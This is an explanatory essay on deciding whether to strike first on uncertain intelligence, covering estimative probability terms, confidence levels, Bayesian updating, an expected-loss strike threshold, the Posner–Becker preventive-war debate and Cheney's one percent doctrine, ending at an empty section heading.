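# Striking First on Uncertain Threat Assessments: False Alarms, Missed Attacks and Exaggerated Threats

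## What does it mean to strike first on an uncertain threat assessment?

A government strikes first on an uncertain threat assessment when it uses force against a danger that its intelligence services consider possible or likely, without knowing whether it is real. A threat assessment is a judgment, usually by an intelligence service, of how likely an opponent is to attack or to gain the means to attack. The best-known recent cases involve suspected weapons programmes: Iraq in 2003, Syria in 2007, and Iran in 2025 and 2026.

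In the simplest case, an intelligence service tells a defence minister that a hostile neighbour will "probably" have a nuclear weapon within two years. The minister must choose whether to strike the neighbour's facilities or wait, without knowing whether the neighbour would get the weapon if left alone. There are four possible outcomes, because either choice could be made whether or not the neighbour would get the weapon.

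| | The threat is real | The threat is not real |
|---|---|---|
| **Strike** | Justified strike | Mistaken strike |
| **Wait** | Missed attack | Justified restraint |

"Justified" here refers only to how the facts turn out, not to whether the decision was legal, moral or well reasoned. A minister who waits when a threat has a 3% chance of being real, and it turns out to be real, falls in the same cell as one who ignored overwhelming evidence. A false alarm is a judgment that a threat is real when it is not, and it leads to a mistaken strike only if somebody acts on it.

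With the evidence fixed, a minister can reduce missed attacks only by accepting more mistaken strikes, and vice versa. The strike threshold, which is how strong the evidence must be before the minister orders a strike, depends on how much harm each error would do. Missed attacks are also easier to discover than mistaken strikes. Everyone learns of a missed attack when it comes, but a strike removes the chance to see what the opponent would have done, so a mistaken strike can pass for a justified one for years.

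### Capability and intention

The word "threat" combines judgments about capability, which is what an opponent could do with the weapons, materials and skills it has or will soon have, and intention, which is what its leaders mean to do. The Defense Intelligence Agency's *2025 DIA Statement for the Record* (2025) separates the two in its assessment of Iran. On capability, the agency judged that Iran would need "probably less than one week" to produce enough weapons-grade uranium for a first device. On intention, it judged that senior leaders had probably not decided to restart the weapons programme Iran had before 2003, and that Iran was almost certainly not producing nuclear weapons. The same assessment can therefore be quoted accurately to support either striking or waiting.

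Intention is the harder of the two to establish, not only because states keep it secret but also because they may not have decided what to do. In his 1964 essay *Words of Estimative Probability*, Sherman Kent, a senior CIA estimator, imagined an officer reporting on aerial photographs. The officer says that there is a new airfield with a 10,000-foot runway, which is close to plain fact. The officer adds that it is "almost certainly" a military airfield, which is an estimate, though of something already true or false. The officer then says that the owners will probably extend the runway and use the field as a strategic base. If the owners have not yet decided this, a spy cannot find it out. A forecast that a neighbour will have a weapon within two years usually includes a judgment of this last kind.

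Colin Gray's *The Implications of Preemptive and Preventive War Doctrines* (2007) defines a pre-emptive strike as a response to an attack that is under way or about to happen, and a preventive strike as a response to a danger that may arise later. The evidence for a preventive strike is usually weaker, because it concerns plans the opponent may not have made, and older, because years can pass between the report and the danger. Gray, a strategist, defends preventive war as an occasional necessity but describes it as "shooting on suspicion". He thinks it unreasonable to demand perfect intelligence, since that would rule out preventive action altogether, and asks only that intelligence be good enough to act on. That seems right, but it leaves open how good the intelligence must be, and a minister cannot answer that without knowing what the intelligence service meant by "probably".

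### What "probably" means

In March 1951 the American intelligence agencies issued an estimate calling a Soviet-bloc attack on Yugoslavia that year a "serious possibility". A few days later the chairman of the State Department's Policy Planning Staff asked Sherman Kent, a member of the Board of National Estimates, what odds the phrase meant. Kent said about 65/35 in favour of an attack, which surprised the chairman, who had taken it to mean much lower odds. Kent then asked the other board members, who had all approved the wording, what odds they had in mind. Their answers ranged from 20/80 to 80/20.

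A larger survey, David Wark's *The Definition of Some Estimative Expressions*, found more agreement on the meaning of some expressions than others. It collected answers from 240 intelligence analysts and 63 policy officers. Among the analysts, 90% put "probably" within ten percentage points of the most common answer, 75%. Only 49% were that close to the most common answer for "serious possibility", and responses ranged from about 25% to 95%. Policy officers generally read lower odds into the same words than analysts did, so warnings conveyed less risk than the analysts intended.

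The confusion can matter a good deal. Before the Bay of Pigs invasion of Cuba in 1961, the Joint Chiefs of Staff told President Kennedy that the plan had a "fair chance" of success. Friedman (2019) recounts in *War and Chance* that the officer who wrote the report had meant this as a warning, and later put the chiefs' odds at roughly three in ten. The head of the Marine Corps read the same words and thought the plan should have worked, and Kennedy believed the chiefs had endorsed it.

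Kent's remedy was a table matching a few phrases to odds, with "probable" at 75%, give or take about 12 points. Some colleagues objected that the figures gave language a false precision, and that many readers would take away only a general impression whatever the writer did. Kent partly conceded the point about precision. His first version had eleven grades, which drew distinctions that the evidence could not support, so he cut them to five. The agencies did not adopt his table, but analysts must now choose their terms from a similar fixed scale under Intelligence Community Directive 203, published as *Analytic Standards* (2015) by ODNI, the office that oversees the American agencies.

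| Term | Equivalent term | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| Almost no chance | Remote | 1–5% |
| Very unlikely | Highly improbable | 5–20% |
| Unlikely | Improbable | 20–45% |
| Roughly even chance | Roughly even odds | 45–55% |
| Likely | Probable | 55–80% |
| Very likely | Highly probable | 80–95% |
| Almost certain | Nearly certain | 95–99% |

On this scale, the minister's "probably" means between 55% and 80%. If the threshold for striking falls within that range, the word doesn't show whether the threshold has been met. The same range applies to reassuring assessments, so if Iran's leaders had "probably" not decided to restart their programme, there was still a 20% to 45% chance that they had.

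The analysts may not have meant exactly that. In The Cipher Brief's *Intelligence Reform Should Include an Updated Probability Yardstick*, a former analyst recalls writing and editing thousands of assessments, only a tiny share of which used the official scale, and proposes replacing its seven bands with four. Wintle, Fraser and colleagues (2019) point out in *Verbal probabilities* that readers neglect such scales too. Printing the numbers in the sentence seems to help. *On measuring agreement with numerically bounded linguistic probability schemes* describes an experiment in which 1,202 people read a made-up intelligence assessment based on NATO's scale. Their understanding matched the intended ranges significantly better when the text gave those ranges, with or without the probability words, than when it gave the words alone.

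### Probability and confidence

Intelligence reports often give a judgment a confidence level (high, moderate or low) as well as a probability. Probability is the chance that a statement is true. Confidence, as the directive uses the term, is how sound the analyst's basis for the estimate is, including the quantity and quality of the sources. The directive forbids analysts to state both in the same sentence because readers confuse them.

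Analysts also confuse likelihood with confidence. A 2019 National Intelligence University paper found that they still disagreed about what confidence levels measured, and called the two ideas "separate but not separable". According to the paper, an analyst could plausibly judge with moderate confidence that one country will probably invade another, but it would be nonsense to judge with low confidence that it will almost certainly invade.

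The Syrian case suggests that the second combination is less absurd than it sounds. In the spring of 2007 American intelligence obtained dozens of photographs taken inside and outside a building at al-Kibar, in the Syrian desert. The *Background Briefing with Senior U.S. Officials on Syria's Covert Nuclear Reactor* (2008) states that the photographs showed a gas-cooled reactor of the type North Korea had used to make plutonium. Officials had no doubt that it was a reactor, but the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Shares Information on NK-Syrian Nuclear Ties* reports that their judgment that it belonged to a nuclear weapons programme was "low-confidence".

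In *Analytic Confidence and Political Decision-Making*, Friedman and Zeckhauser quote Michael Hayden, the CIA director at the time, recalling a conversation with President Bush about the Syrian reactor. Hayden told Bush that the reactor was of course part of a weapons programme, but nobody could find the rest of the programme, such as a plant for extracting the plutonium, so the judgment carried low confidence. Bush replied that his policy required an imminent threat, and that the United States would not strike. Israel destroyed the building on 6 September 2007, before the Syrians had loaded any fuel.

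To make sense of such cases, Friedman and Zeckhauser split confidence into three parts:

- **Reliability of the evidence:** how far the estimate rests on facts about this case, and how far on what the analyst believed beforehand.
- **Range of reasonable opinion:** how widely sensible people could differ after seeing the same evidence.
- **Responsiveness to new information:** how far the estimate might move if more evidence came in.

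Hayden's near-certainty was weak on the first count because it came largely from background knowledge of what a secret reactor of this type is for. In standard decision theory, this should not affect the choice, because a 70% chance counts the same whether it comes from photographs or from general experience. Friedman and Zeckhauser accept this but add that many people think it wrong for a government to do harm without concrete evidence, a moral objection that remains however high the probability is.

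In 2011, President Obama asked advisers how likely it was that Osama bin Laden was living in a compound in Abbottabad, Pakistan, and their answers varied widely. According to Friedman's *War and Chance*, the head of the CIA's bin Laden unit said 95%, the agency's deputy director about 60%, and teams assigned to be sceptical as little as 30% or 40%. Obama complained that the discussion had produced more confusion. Friedman and Zeckhauser (2014), in *Handling and Mishandling Estimative Probability*, argue that a decision-maker can always condense such a spread into one figure. Someone who gave equal weight to estimates of 95% and 40% should act as if the chance were 67.5%. A statement of confidence can usefully add how far that figure might shift if the agencies went on looking, which bears on whether to wait.

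### Revising a probability on new evidence

How should an analyst move from background knowledge to an estimate about a particular case? The starting point is the base rate: how often threats of a given kind turn out to be real, before anyone considers the particular evidence. The evidence then enters through its likelihood ratio, which is how much more probable that evidence is if the threat is real than if it is not. Bayes' rule combines the two, and it is simplest in odds:

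odds after the evidence = odds before the evidence × likelihood ratio

Suppose one in ten suspected programmes of a given kind proves real, so the prior odds are 1 to 9. A report then arrives that is four times as likely if the programme is real as if it is not. Multiplying the prior odds by four gives 4 to 9, which is a probability of 4/13, or about 31%.

Many people expect a higher figure, but counting cases shows why it is lower. Suppose that 10 of 100 suspected programmes are real, and that such a report turns up in 80% of the real cases and 20% of the others. That makes 8 reports about real programmes and 18 about programmes that do not exist, so the share that are correct is 8 out of 26, again about 31%. The report is good evidence, but most of the programmes it points to do not exist because so few of the suspected programmes were real to begin with.

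If the prior odds had been even, the same report would have raised the probability to 80%. Two analysts who start from different base rates can therefore agree about every document in the file and still disagree about whether to strike. They can also disagree about which base rate to use, since a case may belong to several classes with different base rates. A reader who sees only the final probability cannot tell how much of it came from the file, which is one complaint about the American estimates on Iraq before the 2003 war.

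Each further independent report multiplies the odds in the same way. A second report of equal strength would bring them to 16 to 9, or 64%. But if both reports come from the same informant, the second adds little or nothing, and an analyst who multiplies by four again counts the same evidence twice.

The evidence on Al-Kibar shows how much likelihood ratios can differ. For some time the agencies had only overhead images of a large, plain building, and the officials admitted that its purpose was hard to work out. A warehouse might have looked much the same, so the images barely changed the odds that it was a reactor. Photographs of control-rod tubes arranged like those in North Korea's reactor left little doubt, because they would be very unlikely to exist if the building were anything else. But a likelihood ratio applies only to a particular hypothesis, and the photographs were much less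 decisive on whether Syria had a weapons programme. The failure to find a plant for extracting plutonium was some evidence against such a programme.

### Calibration and discrimination

A single estimate is hard to judge right or wrong. If a general gives a battle a 70% chance of success and loses, the estimate may have been poor or the general may have been unlucky. With many estimates, one can check calibration, which is how closely the stated probabilities match how often the events happen. If the estimates are well calibrated, events given a 20% chance should happen about 20% of the time.

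Friedman (2025), in *The World Is More Uncertain Than You Think*, checked 63,130 judgments by 1,894 military and civilian officials from more than forty NATO allies and partners. When the officials gave a statement a 90% chance of being true, it was true 58% of the time. They were also especially prone to false positives, which produce false alarms in threat assessments. These were quick survey answers, and more people work on an agency's finished estimates, so the size of the error may not be the same there. Still, officials rely on the same intuitions when they read estimates and act on them.

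An intelligence service needs good calibration and also discrimination, the ability to give higher probabilities to threats that prove real than to those that do not. If one suspected programme in ten is real, a service that answers "10%" every time will be perfectly calibrated but of no use to a minister deciding which one to bomb.

Poor calibration is easier to correct from outside than a failure to tell real threats from imaginary ones. A minister who knows from a long record that a service's "90%" warnings come true 58% of the time can read "90%" as 58%. If the service gives the same figures to real and imaginary threats, no adjustment will separate them, and the minister needs different evidence or a different service.

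## How probable must a threat be before striking costs less than waiting?

A minister with a perfectly calibrated intelligence service still has to decide whether to strike at a 20% chance of attack or only at 60%. One way to find this strike threshold is to compare the expected loss from striking with the expected loss from waiting. An expected loss is the sum of each possible loss multiplied by its probability, so a 20% chance of losing 100 lives is an expected loss of 20 lives.

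### Deriving the threshold

The comparison uses five quantities:

- *p*, the probability that the threat is real, meaning that the opponent will attack if left alone
- *L*, the loss if the opponent attacks
- *C*, the cost of the strike itself, in lives, money and political damage
- *e*, the share of real attacks that a strike prevents
- *b*, the chance that a strike provokes an attack of the same size that would not otherwise have come

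Waiting has an expected cost of pL. A government that strikes pays C whatever the facts are. If the threat is real, the attack may come anyway, which adds p(1 − e)L. If the threat is not real, the strike may turn a harmless neighbour into an attacker, which adds (1 − p)bL. Striking is therefore cheaper when

pL > C + p(1 − e)L + (1 − p)bL

and solving for p gives the threshold:

p > (C + bL) / ((e + b)L)

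Suppose an attack would cost 100 and a strike costs 10. If the strike always works and never provokes an attack, striking costs less than waiting when the probability of an attack is above 10/100, or 10%. If the strike prevents only half of real attacks, this threshold rises to 10/50, or 20%. If it also has a 10% chance of provoking an attack when none was coming, the threshold rises to 20/60, or 33%.

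In odds, the same condition is

p / (1 − p) > (C + bL) / (eL − C)

The numerator is the loss a mistaken strike causes, and the denominator is the net loss a justified one prevents. In the last case these are 20 and 40, so the odds that the threat is real must be better than 1 to 2. If a strike causes more loss than it prevents (C greater than eL), no probability is high enough to justify it.

In this formula, p is the chance of an attack. Intelligence on a suspected weapons programme usually concerns whether the programme exists, and it is easy to use that probability by mistake. If there is a 31% chance that a neighbour is building a bomb and a 10% chance that it would use one, p is about 3%. A minister could instead use the 31% and let L stand for the harm of living beside a nuclear-armed neighbour, including possible coercion. But L would then have to be much smaller than the loss from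 a nuclear attack.

### Which inputs move the answer most

The table starts from the last example, with its threshold of 33%, and changes one input at a time.

| Input | Threshold if halved | Threshold if doubled |
|---|---|---|
| Loss from an attack (L = 100) | 50% | 25% |
| Cost of the strike (C = 10) | 25% | 50% |
| Share of real attacks prevented (e = 0.5) | 57% | 18% |
| Chance of provoking an attack (b = 0.1) | 27% | 43% |

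The effectiveness of the strike affects the threshold most here. L and C affect it only through their ratio, so doubling one has the same effect as halving the other. When the feared loss is very large, the cost of the strike hardly matters, and the threshold approaches b / (e + b), which is 17% in this example. It doesn't fall to zero because the attack that a strike might provoke is as bad as the one it might prevent.

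Evidence on e and b is scarce. Cheng and Valaitis (2011), in *Shaping an Obama Doctrine of Preemptive Force*, ran regressions on sixty years of attacks by and on the United States and found that American military action did not observably reduce the total number of attacks. Strikes that prevent no more attacks than they provoke are, on average, not worth carrying out. But this result averages over many kinds of military action, and governments tend to use force where they already expect trouble, which can hide a real reduction in attacks. The finding is a reason to doubt that e is close to one, but it doesn't provide a figure for any particular strike.

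The harm a strike does to the attacker is also easy to underestimate, because part of it is political. RAND's *Striking First* (2006), a study for the US Air Force, bases the choice on how certain the threat is and how much better off a state would be striking first than letting the opponent attack. It cites Israel, which decided in October 1973 not to strike Egypt first because the political harm would have outweighed a considerable military advantage.

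### The case for calculating

The threshold formula does not include how soon the attack would come, but international law generally allows a first strike only against an imminent attack. Richard Posner, an American appeals judge known for applying economics to law, argued that imminence should not be an absolute condition. Posner (2004) wrote in *Preventive War* that a rational government would compare costs and benefits.

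Posner gave the example of an adversary that has a 50% chance of attacking once it finishes a military build-up. The attack would cost the victim 100, so the expected cost is 50. Spending 15 on extra defences would reduce that expected cost to 20, for a total of 35. A strike today would cost only 5 and remove the danger completely. Since 5 is less than 35, he concluded that the war was "cost-justified". The sociologist Kieran Healy reprinted the passage in *Posner and Becker Comedy Gold* (2004) and claimed to believe it was a hoax.

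If a strike costs 5 and is certain to prevent an attack that would cost 100, striking costs less than waiting once the chance of attack exceeds 5%. The 50% chance in Posner's example is ten times that threshold, but few real strikes cost so little and are so certain to work. The example is more useful for showing that a minister can also strengthen defences and wait. Suppose the strike cost 30. Without the extra defences, the threshold would be 30%. Posner's figures imply that spending 15 on defences cuts the loss from an attack from 100 to 40, so waiting behind them costs 15 + 40p, where p is the chance of attack. This raises the threshold to 37.5%. Diplomacy can raise it too, if it makes an attack less likely at a low enough cost.

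Posner conceded that the likelihood and size of a distant attack are hard to estimate, and cited the failure to find weapons of mass destruction in Iraq, but he did not think this a compelling argument against preventive war. He granted, though, that a government that strikes first can never be certain the attack would have come, because the attacker might have changed its mind.

Alexander (2013), in *Recipe for a Theory of Self-Defense*, makes a similar point about individuals. All self-defence comes before the harm it is meant to prevent, so the defender cannot be certain that the attack will happen, what it would do, or what else might stop it. Alexander imagines a man in a wheelchair who has had an affair with another man's wife. The husband, who has often said he would kill anyone who did this, is about to enter his office, where he keeps a gun and his wife has left a recorded confession.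 The man in the wheelchair could best defend himself before the husband goes in, but the husband does not yet intend to harm him. A preventive strike raises the same problem, because the opponent may not yet have decided to attack.

The economist Gary Becker, who shared a blog with Posner, argued that governments now need less certainty before acting because weapons have become much more destructive. *Posner and Becker on Preventive War* (2004), a critical blog post, warned that readers could take this to justify war on "even the vaguest hint of intent". More destructive weapons raise L and so lower the threshold, as Becker argued, but never below b / (e + b).

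Some legal scholars drew similar conclusions. Eric Posner and Alan Sykes's *Optimal War and Jus Ad Bellum* (2005) modelled the decision to use force against "rogue" states and argued that the law might properly extend self-defence to pre-emption under certain conditions. John Yoo's *Using Force* (2004) proposed a standard that gives less weight to imminence and more to the magnitude of the harm (L in the formula) and the probability of an attack (p). Yoo thought that scholars had largely borrowed the imminence rule from criminal law and that it made little sense between states.

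The debate continues. The announcement of the Federalist Society's *2026 Mike Lewis Memorial Forum* (2026) lists Yoo as a speaker on whether the law should permit more anticipatory force. It also gives the opposing view that a looser standard would encourage states to use self-defence as a pretext for aggression.

### Whose losses count?

Posner counts costs and benefits "to the nation", while Yoo counts effects on the stability of the international system. Anderson (2004), in *Clauswitz and the ghost in the machine of war*, pointed out that even someone who cares only about consequences must decide whether to count the consequences for everyone or only for their own side.

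Whose losses a government counts can change the threshold. Suppose the cost of 10 for the strike with a 33% threshold covers only the attacking state's losses. If the strike would also kill people on the other side, and counting their deaths adds 20, C rises to 30 and the threshold to 67%. But a government that counts these deaths should also count the people on the other side who would die in the war that followed an attack. If they add 50 to L, the threshold falls to 50%.

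Some people would say that aggressors forfeit their claim to be counted, so the 20 should count only if the threat was not real. A mistaken strike then causes a loss of 40 and a justified one prevents a loss of 40, so the threshold is again 50%. This view seems more plausible for soldiers preparing an attack than for people who happen to live near a laboratory.

A government that leaves foreign losses out of its calculation must also expect others, including hostile states, to do the same. Chris Bertram, a philosopher commenting on Healy's post, objected that Posner's test would justify a nuclear attack by fanatics who cared little about their own survival. A post from Stanford's Center for Internet and Society made a related complaint in its title, *Becker/Posner Forget the Golden Rule* (2004).

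### Errors that nobody sees

Even if everyone agreed on the threshold, political incentives might keep governments from applying it. Alan Dershowitz (2025), an American law professor, argues that leaders hold back too often because people see the deaths that a strike causes but not the deaths it averts. His main example is Germany in the mid-1930s. If Britain and France had attacked and perhaps 15,000 people had died, the public would have condemned the leaders responsible as warmongers, not knowing that the attack had saved tens of millions of lives. He adds that people generally blame leaders less for deaths that follow from inaction. He uses the argument to defend Israel's 2025 attack on Iran.

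The bias described above is real, but there is also one in the other direction, because mistaken strikes are so hard to expose. A leader who strikes can claim to have averted a disaster whether or not the threat was real. Dershowitz writes that nobody will ever know for certain what harm Israel's attack prevented, but nobody can be certain that it prevented any harm either.

Dershowitz also cites the mockery of George W. Bush over Iraq to show how the public treats leaders who act early. But Bush was mocked largely because American forces occupied the country, searched it and did not find the weapons he had said were there. After an air strike, there may be no such search, so an error in the threat assessment can stay hidden.

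The 1930s are also a special case, because we know how they ended. If "tens of millions" means 30 million, then a strike that killed 15,000 people and was certain to succeed would have been worthwhile at a threat probability of only 1 in 2,000. But if the strike had even a 1% chance of starting an equally large war, the threshold would have been roughly 1%, about twenty times higher.

Posner's historical example was Germany's reoccupation of the Rhineland in 1936. In *Consequentialism for Beginners*, the economist John Quiggin (2004) replied that invading Germany over a treaty that all Germans and many others thought grossly unfair would have been highly dangerous and could easily have failed. He doubted that invading would have been right even with hindsight.

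A fair test would also include the feared attacks that never came. RAND's case studies include American deliberations about preventive war against the Soviet Union and a preventive attack on China. The United States didn't strike either country, and neither launched a nuclear attack on it. That doesn't prove the danger was small, but a minister who counted only Hitler's case would calculate that 100% of feared attacks happen.

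### Invading the moon

Multiplying a very large loss by a very small probability produces stranger results. *Invading the Moon* (Healy, 2004) recounts how a satirist calling himself the Medium Lobster applied Posner's method to an invasion by moon men. The parody puts the probability of invasion at 5 × 10⁻⁹, or one in 200 million, and the loss at 3 × 10¹², since it would include the end of all life on Earth. It gives the expected cost as 1,500, but the correct figure is 15,000. Destroying the moon would cost 1,000, with 200 for the nuclear weapons and 800 for the falling wreckage. This is less than either figure for the expected cost of an invasion, so destroying the moon is the rational choice under this method.

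Healy observed that Posner had used much the same method in his book *Catastrophe*, for dangers such as runaway nanotechnology and a particle accelerator accident. Posner admitted in the book that putting a money value on extremely unlikely disasters was essentially arbitrary. Healy thought it wrong to admit this and still use the method to decide whether to invade a country.

The threshold formula helps show where the parody goes wrong. With a loss this large, the cost of the strike makes almost no difference, and the decision depends on how p compares with b. If blowing up the moon had a one in 100 million chance of causing the same catastrophe, the Lobster should wait. Nobody can tell a probability of one in 200 million from one in 100 million, so the calculation cannot settle whether to strike.

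A defender of Posner could reply that this is an argument for estimating b, not for giving up calculation. That seems right when someone can estimate both numbers. The argument is a more serious problem for a policy such as Dick Cheney's one percent doctrine, which treated a small chance of catastrophe as a certainty.

### Should there be a rule instead?

Even with ordinary probabilities, the inputs are uncertain. *The Use of Force Against States That Might Have Weapons of Mass Destruction* argues that the hardest future crises will involve intelligence that is open to reasonable debate and impossible to resolve with much certainty. *Posner and Becker on Preventive War* starts with a 50% chance of an attack costing 100 and a strike costing 25, then allows each number to be wrong by 30% in either direction. Errors of that size could change which option costs less. At one extreme, the expected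 cost of waiting is 24.5 and the cost of striking is 32.5, while at the other they are 84.5 and 17.5.

The post goes too far in concluding that such a formula is hardly any help in making decisions. The first extreme requires all three estimates to be wrong in the direction that favours striking. If the errors are independent and as likely to be high as low, the average costs are still 50 for waiting and 25 for striking. Uncertainty can change which choice has the lower expected cost only if the errors mostly favour the same choice.

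Quiggin argued that errors in these estimates mostly point the same way. He agreed with Posner that consequences are what matter, but distinguished between judging each war separately and judging a general rule, such as a rule against pre-emptive wars. Perfectly rational people would do best to decide case by case, but he argued that real people tend to think those who are different from them are more malicious and less rational than they really are, which makes p too high. People also overestimate their own competence, which makes e too high, and C and b too low.

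These errors compound. Suppose the true chance of an attack is 20%, and a strike would prevent half of real attacks but have a 10% chance of provoking one if none was coming. With the usual costs of 100 for an attack and 10 for a strike, the expected cost is 20 for waiting and 28 for striking, so the minister should wait. But suppose the minister believes the chance of an attack is 40%, a strike would prevent 80% of real attacks, and the chance of provoking one is only 2%. The expected cost then appears to be 40 for waiting and about 19 for striking. The minister strikes, expecting to reduce the cost by about 21, but actually raises the expected cost by 8.

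With the true figures above, a mistaken strike increases losses by 20 and a justified one reduces them by 40, so a ban does better than case-by-case judgment if fewer than a third of the threats that the government would have struck are real. Overconfidence alone may not bring the share that low. The NATO officials in Friedman's survey were badly overconfident, yet well over a third of the statements they rated 90% likely were true.

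Quiggin also wrote that in many cases where leaders considered a pre-emptive war but held back, the danger passed peacefully, and that many wars meant to bring quick victory became long ones that often ended in defeat. He gave no count of the cases, so it is hard to say whether the historical record supports him.

One of Quiggin's readers objected that if preventive war is sometimes the best choice, a rule against it gives the wrong answer in those cases, which is usually considered an argument against following rules. The objection is strong only if governments can recognise those cases, which Quiggin doubted. Another reader, Eve Garrard, pointed out that people can also be overconfident in deciding not to fight, and cited the failures to intervene in Rwanda and Darfur.

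In reply to objections of this second kind, Quiggin (2004), in *Incompleteness and the precautionary principle*, argued that the results of going to war are harder to predict than the results of waiting. Any estimate leaves out some surprises, and surprises are usually unpleasant, so estimates tend to be too optimistic, especially about things that people understand poorly, such as war. The results of waiting a few months are easier to describe, since the threat will either grow or fade. One commenter objected that Bush saw the greater unknown in leaving Saddam Hussein alone with weapons he might give to terrorists. Quiggin's argument is persuasive for short delays, particularly if more evidence is coming, but less so for a policy of never striking.

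Quiggin made an exception for clear and imminent threats, which brings his rule close to the legal requirement that Posner and Yoo wanted to relax. The exception also suggests a reason to keep that requirement, even for someone who cares only about consequences. When an attack is already in preparation, a government has to guess much less about the opponent's intentions, so its estimate of p is less likely to be badly wrong.

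A rule for when to strike can also change how opponents behave. Healy noted that an adversary who expects a pre-emptive attack may decide to strike first. A known willingness to strike can therefore raise p before anyone has struck, whereas b covers only the reaction to an actual strike. Bertram reported David Rodin's related argument that a state planning preventive wars gives other states grounds, under its own doctrine, to attack it.

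Another of Healy's commenters claimed that preventive war was outlawed at Nuremberg for a different reason. He argued that the drafters of the principles knew such a war could sometimes be rational, but thought the inputs to the calculation were too subjective, because a government that had already decided on war could choose numbers that justified it.

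## What did Cheney's one percent doctrine say, and is it sound?

In November 2001, the CIA director, George Tenet, briefed Vice President Dick Cheney about Pakistani nuclear scientists who had met Osama bin Laden and his deputy, Ayman al-Zawahiri, in Afghanistan a few weeks before the September 11 attacks. According to Ron Suskind's *The One Percent Doctrine* (2006), Cheney said that if there was a 1% chance that the scientists were helping al-Qaeda build or develop a nuclear weapon, "we have to treat it as ...". He added that it was "not about our analysis or finding a preponderance of evidence".

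Later writers quote the remark from Suskind's book, so its wording depends on Suskind and on whoever described the briefing to him. Cheney was talking about one case, but Suskind presented the remark as a general standard that guided the administration for years.

### What the scientists had done

*Pakistani Nuclear Scientists* (Albright and Higgins, 2002) summarizes what was known about the two main suspects. Sultan Bashiruddin Mahmood had designed a reactor that could make plutonium for bombs, and Chaudiri Abdul Majeed was an expert on nuclear fuel. After retiring, they founded a charity that worked in Afghanistan. Pakistan detained them in October 2001 at America's request, and they reportedly admitted to long discussions with bin Laden that August about nuclear, chemical and biological weapons. Bin Laden said he could get radioactive material, and they told him it would not make a nuclear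 bomb.

Mahmood failed half a dozen lie-detector tests. His son claimed in the Lawrence Journal-World's *Bin Laden sought Pakistani's help to make nuclear weapons* that bin Laden had asked for help with a bomb and that his father had refused. Mahmood later told the Pakistani newspaper Dawn that he had only wanted money for a technical college. Albright and Higgins thought it more likely that the scientists had passed on nuclear secrets. But they concluded that the group had not given al-Qaeda the means to make a weapon by October 2001, even if al-Qaeda already had the plutonium or enriched uranium.

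The official WMD Commission's *Case Study* of al-Qaeda in Afghanistan found that American agencies were apparently right to judge that the group probably did not have a nuclear device or the material for one. Peter Bergen, writing for the Combating Terrorism Center at West Point, found no evidence that al-Qaeda's nuclear efforts ever got beyond talk.

Cheney's 1% was probably too low for the chance that the scientists were helping al-Qaeda, since they do seem to have given it some help. The attack he feared was much less likely, because al-Qaeda would still have had to obtain the material, build a bomb and deliver it. If there was a 50% chance that the scientists were helping, and a 2% chance that their help would lead to an attack, the chance of an attack by this route was 1%.

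### Three ways to read the remark

Cheney's doctrine can be read in three ways. He may have meant that a very large possible loss can justify acting even when its probability is low. He may have meant that the government should do exactly the same thing at 1% as it would at 100%. Or he may have meant that the response should no longer depend on what analysts find.

Suskind took the remark in the last sense. He told The American Prospect that it separated analysis from action and made "mere suspicion" the standard for using American power. Some reviewers agreed, including Barton Gellman of the *Washington Post*. According to The Week's *The One Percent Doctrine*, Gellman took the remark to mean that evidence no longer mattered much.

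Cheney's words support the same-response reading most directly. He said the government should respond as if the scientists were helping al-Qaeda, not that they certainly were. The no-analysis reading has less support. In American civil trials, a preponderance of evidence means "more likely than not", so a leader who refuses to wait for it may only be refusing to wait until the chance of a threat passes 50%. "Not about our analysis" goes further, but it is hard to take literally, because only analysis can show whether the chance is 1% or one in a million.

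### Acting at low probability

The high-stakes reading is sound. In *Precaution Against Terrorism*, Stern and Wiener (2006) give the example of a 1% chance each year of an attack that would kill 500,000 people. The expected loss is 5,000 lives a year, which no government should ignore.

Whether it justifies a strike depends on how much harm the strike would do. Under the threshold formula, a strike that killed 2,000 people, always worked and never provoked an attack would be worthwhile at any probability above 0.4%. For a war that killed 50,000 people, the threshold would be 10%. A risk of 1% a year comes to about 9.6% over ten years, so even that war would come close to the threshold if it removed the risk for a decade and nothing less deadly could.

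The legal scholar Cass Sunstein, one of the doctrine's critics, accepts this much. A City Journal review of his work quotes him as writing that a 1% chance of 10,000 deaths deserves no less attention than a 50% chance of 200. The expected loss is 100 lives in both cases. *The Catastrophic Harm Precautionary Principle* (Sunstein, 2006) also defends taking precautions against worst cases, partly because people sometimes fail to appreciate the expected value of truly catastrophic losses, and partly because politicians put off precautions that cost money now and bring benefits much later.

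### Treating 1% as certainty

The same-response reading multiplies the expected loss by a hundred. In Stern and Wiener's example, that raises it from 5,000 lives to 500,000. A minister who believed that figure would accept a war that killed 400,000 people to remove one year's risk.

It also calls for committing as many soldiers and as much money to a 1% threat as to a 50% threat of the same size. An intelligence service's skill at telling likely threats from unlikely ones is wasted if the government treats everything above 1% alike. The legal philosopher Jeremy Waldron, writing in the London Review of Books, gives an example from 2003. American authorities suspected that al-Qaeda was hiding the locations of targets in the pixels of digital photographs, and soldiers repeatedly arrived in large numbers at Grand Central Station in New York. The suspicion turned out to be almost entirely unfounded.

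Suppose a government faces a hundred threats, each with a 1% chance of being real, and strikes at all of them. On average, 99 of the strikes will be mistaken and one will be justified. If the threats are independent, there is a 37% chance that all hundred strikes will be mistaken.

Ninety-nine mistaken strikes out of 100 might still be acceptable if each did very little harm. Suppose an attack would do 100 units of harm and a strike does 10. Waiting then leads to an expected 100 units of harm, while striking at all 100 suspected threats does 1,000, even if every strike works. Striking does less harm than waiting only if each strike does less than 1 unit.

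Even leaving aside the harm and expense of the strike itself, striking can be a bad choice when the probability of an attack is 1%, because for every opponent who would attack there are 99 harmless ones the strike might provoke. The strike reduces the expected loss from attacks only if its chance of provoking a harmless opponent to attack is less than one ninety-ninth of its chance of preventing a real attack. If it prevents half of real attacks, its chance of provoking one must be below about 0.5%. If that chance were 2%, a hundred such strikes would prevent half an attack on average and provoke about two.

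A defender of Cheney could reply that the provoked attacks would probably be smaller. Raiding a suspected bomb laboratory might lead to a truck bombing, not a nuclear explosion. A 10% chance of provoking an attack one-hundredth as large counts as only 0.1% in the formula. This reply is fair for a raid on a terrorist cell but much weaker for an attack on Pakistan, which had nuclear weapons. In either case the decision depends on fractions of a percentage point, and no record of past forecasts is likely to show whether estimates that small are right.

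Waldron also applies the doctrine to torture. Many opponents of torture make an exception for a prisoner who knows where a nuclear bomb is hidden. If a 1% chance counts as certainty, the exception would also cover any prisoner with a 1% chance of knowing, and on average 99 out of 100 such prisoners would know nothing.

### The risks of the precaution

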